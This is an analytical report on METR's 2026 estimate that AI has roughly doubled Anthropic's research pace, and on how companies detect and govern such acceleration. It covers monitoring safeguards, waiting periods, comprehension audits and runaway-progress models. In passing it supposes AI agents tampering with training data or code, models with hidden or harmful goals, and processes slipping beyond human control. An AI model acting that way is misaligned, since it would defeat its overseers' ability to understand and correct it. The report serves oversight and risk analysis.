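### Tasks that are easy to check

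The AECI consists of tasks with answers that a program or a marking scheme can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. The index may therefore cover the abilities that are improving fastest, and a company that puts more effort into this kind of training will raise the index's slope by more than it raises its models' general ability. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason and is less certain about broader ones.

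Capability trends could also understate the speed-up. METR found that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez relays METR's example that scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Tests made of problems with known answers can't measure that progress.

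The most relevant tasks for estimating the multiplier are those of AI research, and some of them, such as choosing a direction or judging a surprising result, are hard to check. Suppose progress on checkable abilities is 1.9 times as fast as before, and progress on hard-to-check abilities is 1.2 times as fast. If we weight the two equally, overall progress is about 1.55 times as fast. The 1.2 is only an illustration, because nobody has a long series of scores for hard-to-check abilities.

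### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has published its own estimates of the speed-up in its system cards. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae reports that METR said its estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 use the same index and mostly the same models, and METR's interval includes all three, so they shouldn't be read as independent measurements of a rising pace. The rise does show how much the estimate depends on the newest models. An outsider who can use only released models will get a lower figure than someone inside the company, and will get it months later. Anthropic's August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR got 1.97 from the company's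 private numbers, Rodriguez says. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Was it compute?

METR was confident in ruling out training compute as the cause, although Anthropic certainly uses more of it than a year ago. Compute can make the line steeper only if its growth speeds up. Growth at a constant percentage rate adds about the same number of points each year, so it contributes equally to both slopes.

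A rough calculation supports METR without the redacted evidence. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the old progress and software kept its old pace. To raise total progress to 1.9 times its old rate, compute would have to contribute 2.8 times as many points a year. Training compute would then have to grow about 55-fold a year, up from 4.2-fold. If compute supplied only a third of the old progress, it would have to grow about 200-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and could hardly have missed an increase of that size.

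This argument rules out compute as the whole explanation, but Ord's objection requires a single run at four times the trend, which is a much smaller departure from the trend. METR's statement covers that case only to the extent that its figures showed where each model stood relative to the company's own compute trend.

### Where the 80% comes from

The public evidence for METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is mostly circumstantial. The timing fits, since the trend line steepens when Claude begins to work alone for hours. METR thinks other causes can't explain why the acceleration lasted. Anthropic's researchers also describe specific ways AI speeds them up. Rodriguez quotes one who told METR of finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". The Slack polls of productivity also support the guess, but only weakly.

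The argument about duration is the weakest of these. The 2024 acceleration lasted even though AI did little of the research, because developers could keep improving and scaling up reinforcement learning. For the argument to hold, METR would need to know that Anthropic had no similar new method in 2025. The estimates of algorithmic progress that might show this are among the evidence Bot Mutiny lists as redacted.

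METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% therefore applies only to October 2026, not to the whole year that the 1.9 covers.

To turn the share into a multiplier, let $R$ be the slope ratio and let $a$ be AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1, AI adds $a(R-1)$. For $R = 1.9$ and $a = 0.8$, AI adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

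The acceleration multiplier instead divides today's pace by today's pace without AI:

$$M = \frac{R}{1+(1-a)(R-1)}$$

This gives 1.9 divided by 1.18, or 1.6. The two answers differ because the second accounts for the gains the company would have made anyway. Both are well below 1.9. The next table applies the formula to the range METR considers plausible and to a lower share for AI.

| Slope ratio $R$ | AI's share $a$ | Pace without AI | Multiplier $M$ |
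|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

At a ratio of 1.9, raising AI's share from 50% to 80% increases the multiplier by 0.3. Raising the ratio from 1.3 to 1.9 at a share of 80% has about the same effect. More precise benchmarks would therefore help less than better evidence about the cause.

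If AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast before October 2025, the multiplier for the central case rises from 1.6 to about 1.7. If both the pace and AI's share rose during the year, today's multiplier is also higher than one calculated from the year's average pace and today's share. For example, if the pace climbed steadily from 1.3 to 2.5 times its old level (an average of 1.9) and AI's share of the increase climbed from 40% to 80%, the multiplier would have risen from 1.1 to 1.9 within the year.

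### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material, but it writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

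Sam McCandlish responded for Anthropic on the day of publication. In the statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that METR was completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons and planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

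His argument is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but a weaker reason to keep the evidence from everyone outside METR and Anthropic, since a reader bound to secrecy can't give anyone a roadmap. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. A second team of evaluators could also read the full report in confidence and publish only its own estimate of AI's share. An estimate of 75% would make METR's 80% much easier to trust, while an estimate of 40% would lower the multiplier in the central case from 1.6 to about 1.2.

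## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

A company has to decide before the evidence is complete whether it has crossed its threshold, because benchmark scores show a speed-up in research only months after it happens. Anthropic made this judgement twice in 2026. In August it concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest released model had.

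### Why a speed-up shows late

Suppose a company's index score has been rising by 10 points a year, and the pace suddenly doubles to 20. The gap between new models' scores and the old trend then grows by 10 points a year. Each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, so a gap of less than two standard errors, or 4 points, could easily be chance. The gap takes 0.4 years, or about five months, to reach 4 points. By then, the company has made progress that would have taken about ten months at the old pace.

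The wait will often be longer than five months. The true gap is 4 points by then, but measurement error will make the measured gap smaller than that for about half of all models. A 90% chance of a clear result requires a gap of about 6.6 points, which takes eight months. A model's score also reflects only the research its developers finished before the large training run began, so if the run and the tests after it take three months, the wait grows by another three months.

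A gradual speed-up is harder to spot than a sudden one. If the pace rises steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over twelve months, it takes nearly 11 months for the gap from the old trend to reach 4 points. By then the pace is 1.9 times the old one.

Showing that the pace of progress has doubled takes longer than showing that it has sped up at all. Suppose the company finishes a model every two months, knows its old trend exactly, and fits a new line to the models since the change. After six months it has four models, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old runs from about 0.9 to 3.1. After a year it has seven, and the interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4.

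The company can get an earlier signal by accepting weaker evidence. A gap of one standard error takes only about two and a half months to appear. But if nothing has changed, each new model still has a 16% chance of showing such a gap by luck. With six models a year, the company would have a false alarm in about two years out of three. Waiting for a gap of two standard errors would reduce that to about one year in eight.

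Benchmark scores are a lagging indicator because they show an acceleration only after it has happened. Researcher uplift and the efficiency of new training methods in small test runs are leading indicators, which change earlier.

### Delays for people outside the company

Outsiders get the signal later than the company because employees use new models before the public sees them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation. If outsiders in the example saw each score four months after the company, they would get their first clear sign after nine months instead of five. Even METR worked only from records and interviews at Anthropic, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

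Companies also withhold evidence they consider commercially sensitive, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found informative. Other researchers then have to trust METR or wait until the same change appears in public scores.

Finally, a company may see faster progress but not know whether AI caused it. Once everyone uses AI, no comparison group remains to show how fast research would have gone without it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of the speed-up, and that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A company that waited for agreement on the cause might never declare that it had crossed its threshold.

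### Anthropic's statements from August to November

In May, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. Anthropic addressed that possibility directly in later statements.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report, covering models up to 15 July | AI makes research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
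| August | Private version of the same report | The best estimate is just below 2, and it is "plausible" that the true figure is higher |
| 26 October | Prospectus for the sale of its shares | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has missed such an acceleration before, and may imminently meet the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
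| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The August report was 186 pages long, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it did not have to. But the public version was more reassuring than the private one on the most important number. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private version, and Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

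METR was right about this. The estimate was so close to 2 that the true figure had almost an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which lowers that chance to perhaps 40%. "Less than two" was therefore the more likely answer, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close it was.

METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, since someone who gives the crossing a 40% chance would find it plausible but still lean against it.

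How likely a crossing should be before a company declares it depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. If $p$ is the probability that the company has crossed, declaring is the better choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed crossing}}$$

If the probability that the threshold has been crossed is 40%, the company should declare a crossing unless a false alarm would be at least two thirds as harmful as a missed crossing. If a missed crossing would be four times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should declare at any probability above 20%. A false alarm may divert researchers, delay products and make people take the next alarm less seriously. But the threshold exists to give early warning, so it would be odd to treat the two errors as almost equally harmful. Anthropic had good grounds for treating the threshold as met in August,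 even though it probably had not yet doubled its pace.

### How the statements fit together

The system card of 9 November covers a single model, while the filing of 10 November covers the company's pace of research. According to Zinner, the card states that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. But the policy counts an expected doubling of the company's pace as well as an actual one, and the company can expect later models to double the pace even if the current model doesn't.

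The change since August is also easy to explain. Suppose the speed-up was 1.97 in mid-July and grew by 30% a year, slower than most of the growth discussed so far. The speed-up would have passed 2 in about three weeks and reached 2.1 by 10 November. Five days before the determination, METR's report also gave Anthropic an outside estimate of about 2 for its recent pace. According to thezvi, Cotra read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

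Another criterion in the policy is whether the trend, if it continued, would probably bring even greater acceleration. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which supports the view that it would. However, METR was not confident in this assessment because its view of particular bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

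Anthropic's decision therefore seems reasonable, but it explained the decision poorly. It did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also redacted evidence from METR's report, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow AI safety had to learn of the decision from a filing written for investors. A company has a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks before it sells them shares. Without the share sale, the public might have heard about the crossing much later.

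### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic planned to have several safeguards in place by the time it reached the threshold. Under the most ambitious, which it calls "eyes on everything", it would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for hidden or harmful goals in its models, partly by studying their internal workings. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its models' safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Zinner reports that Anthropic keeps these plans separate from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

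The plan to record everything addresses a danger Anthropic described in its filing, that as AI takes on more of the work, some processes "may become difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The records would help investigators after an incident, but they would not by themselves make anyone understand the work, and people would have to rely on AI to read most of them.

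On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described further steps in an essay. The fullest account is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If its safeguards are still inadequate in January, it will wait longer. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow, and began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

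The postponement began before Anthropic determined that the threshold had been met, so it can't simply have been a response to that determination. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, notes that Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October, also to protect the weights. This suggests that Anthropic was not yet satisfied with its security when it declared the threshold met. Small-scale research continued during the delay, so the postponed run may include several more weeks of new ideas, and the company may lose less than six weeks of progress.

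Anthropic also began a trial waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. This gives human researchers two weeks to study a new model before it influences later ones, and gives safety work a short head start.

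### The proposal for a legal speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the United States require a similar wait of all frontier developers, but for 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He also wants the law to require outside tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally. Authorities could stop training or internal use as well as public release.

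Making researchers wait before using each new model would slow research only a little at present. If better models are doubling the pace of research every year, a 14-day wait would keep researchers 14 days behind the newest AI and slow research by about 3%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 11% to 16%, or one to two months of progress a year. These figures leave out the further delay when slower research makes the next models late.

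The wait would matter far more if AI could build its own successor quickly. If a model needed only one day, there could be hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait would limit this to about 24, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to between four and six. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison works in that the wait has little effect on a slow feedback loop but a large effect on a fast one.

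The rule also makes it much easier to decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Regulators would need to know when training ended, whether the new model was much more capable than the last, and how the company was using it, but they would not need to know the multiplier or AI's share of it. A company could still weaken the rule by splitting a large improvement into several and describing each as too small to count.

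Some critics think the proposal goes too far. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei offers no way to ensure that the officials with the power to stop AI systems can be trusted. The site adds that the law would bind only American companies, and Amodei thinks their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Losing one or two months a year would use up a noticeable part of that lead, though much less than the total of all the waiting periods would suggest.

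David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of using regulation against its competitors. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks says that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, whereas frontier models use about $10^{27}$. A start-up that adapted an open model above the $10^{25}$ limit might then have to follow all the rules. If Sacks is right about the lobbying, this is a good objection to the law's scope, but lawmakers could raise the limit and keep the waiting period.

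Other critics think the proposal does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts doubt it would stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei believes stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The disagreement is partly about what happens when the wait ends. A wait of two or three months is useful if researchers can find out in that time whether a model is safe, and if an agency will extend the wait when they can't. The wait only postpones the risk if nobody knows how to test for the dangerous properties.

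One commentator on X accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and then presenting the delay as restraint. The October prospectus is some evidence against this, since Anthropic had already given the security of the weights as its reason. But outsiders can't tell whether the run would have been late anyway, which makes any voluntary delay hard to verify.

### Forecasts, leading indicators and a lower alarm

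Accepting forecasts as evidence lets a company act before the doubling appears in its scores. If the multiplier doubles every year, a company that declares the threshold met when it expects to reach 2 within six months will declare it at about 1.4. Those six months roughly make up for the delay in the first example. But a company can adjust a forecast to suit its interests, and readers can't check it in time.

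Anthropic could make its forecasts more credible by giving METR a predicted index score, with a range, for each new model before training ends, and publishing the prediction when it releases the model. It has already shown METR its forecasts for one future model. After half a dozen releases, readers would know whether the company tends to predict too much progress or too little.

Leading indicators would also give an earlier signal. Suppose the compute that a small model needs to reach a fixed score has been halving every year, and begins to halve every six months. If the company can measure that compute to within 10%, the change will exceed two standard errors after about three months, and the company won't have to wait for a large training run to detect it. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. The speed-up of 1.97 for mid-July came from a leading indicator, whereas the September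 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

A leading indicator can give early warning because it measures something other than overall progress. But savings in small training runs may not carry over to large ones, and uplift, the productivity researchers gain from AI, doesn't reliably speed up overall progress. A company should use several leading indicators and check them later against the scores of finished models. If measured uplift doubled six months ago and scores are still not rising faster, either the measurement was wrong or something else is holding research back.

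A lower alarm level would also help. If the multiplier doubles every year, it goes from 1.5 to 2 in five months. A company that sets its alarm at 1.5 and takes five months to detect the crossing will notice it just as the multiplier reaches 2. But smaller speed-ups are harder to detect. If the pace in the first example had jumped to 1.5 times its old level instead of 2, the gap would have taken nearly ten months to reach two standard errors.

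The standard of proof therefore matters as much as the level at which the alarm is set. A company that sets an alarm at 1.5 and demands strong statistical evidence may get no earlier warning than one that sets it at 2 and acts on its best estimate. The lower alarm should go off when the best estimate, based mainly on leading indicators, reaches 1.5. For the formal threshold of 2, a company should publish its estimate of the probability that it has crossed the threshold, and commit in advance to the probability at which it will act.

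### Outside assessors

An outside assessor has less reason than the company to delay an unwelcome conclusion, but depends on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. For the reviews that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

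These reviews were also too slow to warn anyone in time, though they could still correct the record. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its view of it 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

Evaluators who work inside the company could be much faster. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-like access to its new models since mid-October. They could, for example, publish their own monthly estimate of the probability that the company has crossed its threshold, which would be more informative than calling a crossing "plausible". But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out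 that the company still decides whether to grant such access, and that these evaluators are far less independent than bank examiners. Evaluators may hesitate to publish a high probability if the company can send them away. A law that guaranteed access would remove most of this pressure.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether people still understand the research, instead of waiting for a measure of its speed. It argues that most metrics of AI automation lag behind it, and that nobody has established which values should make a company stop. It also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some respondents doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One argued that the more concrete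 a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of runaway progress.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it and then question the people responsible for it, who are not allowed to use AI during the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues compare this to a thesis defence. The team must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and that they are familiar with the main results and their analysis. Different people can answer for different parts, as long as someone understands each important part.

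If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. Teams can appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

Some signs suggest that researchers' understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also found that contributors to leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, while people write fewer review comments per line. This drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI writes wordier code, which lowers the number of comments per line even if reviewers are equally careful. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies that build frontier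 models.

An audit can take place within days of the work, without the long wait for a new model and its scores. It also doesn't require estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. Because auditors examine only a sample, a company can run audits regularly. If people can't explain one in ten pieces of work, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one such case. If they can't explain one in twenty, the chance is 64%. Auditors who concentrate on the most important work may have a better chance of finding such cases there, but they will learn less about the company as a whole.

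Comprehension audits can't replace a threshold for the pace of research. They measure the loss of understanding that can come with automation, but not how much faster research is moving, which the multiplier measures. A company could pass every audit while moving three times as fast as before, leaving governments and outside safety researchers less time to respond. A company could also fail audits while its pace was unchanged.

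They also don't test everything people would need to understand. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect teams to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could therefore give a perfect account of how it trained a model and still not know that the model had learned to behave badly in rare situations. But a team that understood its training data and code would have a better chance of noticing if an AI agent had tampered with them.

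## What a given multiplier says about loss of control

Knowing that AI has doubled a company's pace doesn't tell us how likely people are to lose control of its systems. We also need to know how high the multiplier could go and how dangerous each level would be. Over a fixed period, such as the next twelve months, the risk is

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = \sum_i P(m_i)\,P(\text{loss of control} \mid m_i, S)$$

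where the $m_i$ are the levels the multiplier might reach and $S$ stands for the safeguards in place, such as security against theft and monitoring of AI agents. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Highest multiplier in the year | Chance of reaching it | Chance of loss of control at that level | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 3 to 10 | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
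| Above 10 | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total is about 2.4%, and most of it comes from the least likely row. Learning that today's multiplier is 1.9 instead of 1.6 would change the second column only slightly. Replacing the 20% with 2% would cut the total to about 0.6%, and no data could show which figure is right.

The estimate is therefore most sensitive to the inputs with the least evidence. METR and Anthropic have measured the present pace, but for future levels we have only forecasts and models of the feedback loop. There is even less evidence about the chance of losing control at a given level, because nobody has observed a loss of control. Estimates of that chance rest on arguments, forecasts and a few incidents in which safeguards failed.

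Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the speed of progress matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". The multiplier can therefore help us estimate how fast the risk is changing, but we need a separate estimate of how large the risk already is.

### When progress would run away

The top row of the table would be very unlikely if a multiplier of 2 led quickly to much higher ones. Whether it does depends on whether the extra research done by better AI outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding each new improvement.

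Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides a standard way to compare them. Suppose a single AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Its first two papers take two months and double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

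Forethought summarises this with a number $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research and the chips stay the same, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

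| $r$ | First four doublings (days) | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 61, 122, 243 | 13 times higher |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74 | About 45 times higher |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,000 times higher |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17 | No limit after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8 | No limit after 2.7 months |

Nothing improves without limit, so $r$ must eventually fall towards zero. Forethought sees no particular reason why the limit should be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate research.

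Past data give some idea of $r$, because human researchers also face diminishing returns. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised its guess to between 1 and 4, to allow for improvements these figures don't measure, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips was growing. The final range allows for anything from a rapid slowdown to an explosion.

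Progress could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. With $r$ at 0.7, software efficiency would still double five times in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with today's yearly progress from software and hardware together, but these doublings would start from AI that can already do all the research.

### While people still do part of the work

Forethought's condition assumes complete automation, but people still controlled the research at Anthropic in October 2026. We can adapt the condition by letting $\varphi$ be the number of times total research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles, with staff and chips held constant. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-\varphi}$ times as long as the last, so doublings get faster only if $r\varphi$ is above 1. The value of $\varphi$ is 1 under complete automation, as in Forethought's case, and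 lower if AI helps with only some of the work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether this kind of condition held in September. If it did, AI progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips from outside, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. The paper took $r$ to be 1, because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. It estimated that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the next doubling to arrive as quickly as the last, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by roughly 15%.

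Cunningham and colleagues estimated that uplift actually grew by 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift rose over those 16 points from 1 to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added 9%. In the notation above, $\varphi$ is about 0.56, and each doubling would take about 36% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", but seemed to be getting stronger.

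This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. In one cited estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year. That would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7% per point, which the 9% would already meet. But the reported uplift of 4 was probably too high, and it applies to researchers' labour, which is only one input to research. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a labour uplift of 4 doubles research effort, and the gain is only about 4% per point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

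The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to run away, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 1.7 times. The gap narrows if we count labour as half of research, since the loop would then have to be three to four times stronger.

METR's November findings allow a rough check. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic's index score rises by about 26 points a year. Suppose AI caused the whole acceleration and made software progress 2.5 times as fast by the end of the year. AI would have had to multiply the company's research effort by 2.5, or by 5.7 if ideas get harder to find as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Over 26 points, that is a gain of 4% to 7% per point. If AI's contribution came entirely in the last six months, the gain is 7% to 11%.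 Even a doubling of overall progress therefore doesn't show that the loop has reached the required 15%.

A company can reach a multiplier of 2 even if the feedback loop between better models and faster research is too weak to sustain itself, because its staff, chips and revenue are also growing. To judge whether progress will keep accelerating on its own, we need to know how much the multiplier rises with each improvement in the models.

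### What could stop the loop

The main argument against runaway growth is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better AI doesn't immediately produce more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace research compute. They fitted two versions of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

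Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also waste fewer runs and learn more from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These workarounds would help less if the best new methods worked only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capability would stall once compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

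Training also takes time, so if each new generation of model needed a run of several months, even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait that long for its successor. But a developer can use part of an efficiency gain to shorten runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If every generation did the same, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and together they would total no more than 90 days. Each generation would have to find another 30-fold gain, which would be hard. Still, Forethought is probably right that training time would delay an explosion more than prevent it.

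The third obstacle is that AI may quickly exhaust the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and start from the common observation that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. AI may also improve only one part of a process. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The total falls to 55% of the original, and can't go below 50% until someone improves the other step. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

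The loop might also run away only for tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while broader abilities improve at their old pace. That would limit the effect on the economy, but it would reassure us less about loss of control, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would constrain Anthropic within a year, but it was not confident. This is a reason to expect somewhat more acceleration than we would have in September, though it is weak evidence about what happens after several more doublings.

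### Cotra's extrapolation

Forethought, Whitfill and Wu, Cunningham and colleagues, and Naam all published their work before METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Cotra wrote the next day that METR's report was the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year.

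A sequence in Rodriguez's account shows how quickly progress can compound. In it, Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on, halving each time, all the later steps together take just one more year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each step takes half as long as the one before. If each step took 80% as long, the later steps together would take four years. If the speed-up stayed at 2, progress would never run away. METR found that one step took half as long as the step before it, but one such ratio isn't enough to know whether the next will be the same. The newest data suggest that the pace is still rising, but the evidence for this comes from only a few models.

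Cotra and Cunningham et al. also answer different questions. Cotra extrapolates from a company whose chips and staff are growing, whereas Cunningham et al. ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without that growth. Progress could accelerate for another year or two, with growing revenue paying for more chips, before it could keep accelerating without that growth. For people trying to keep control, the abilities the models reached in the meantime would matter more than the chips.

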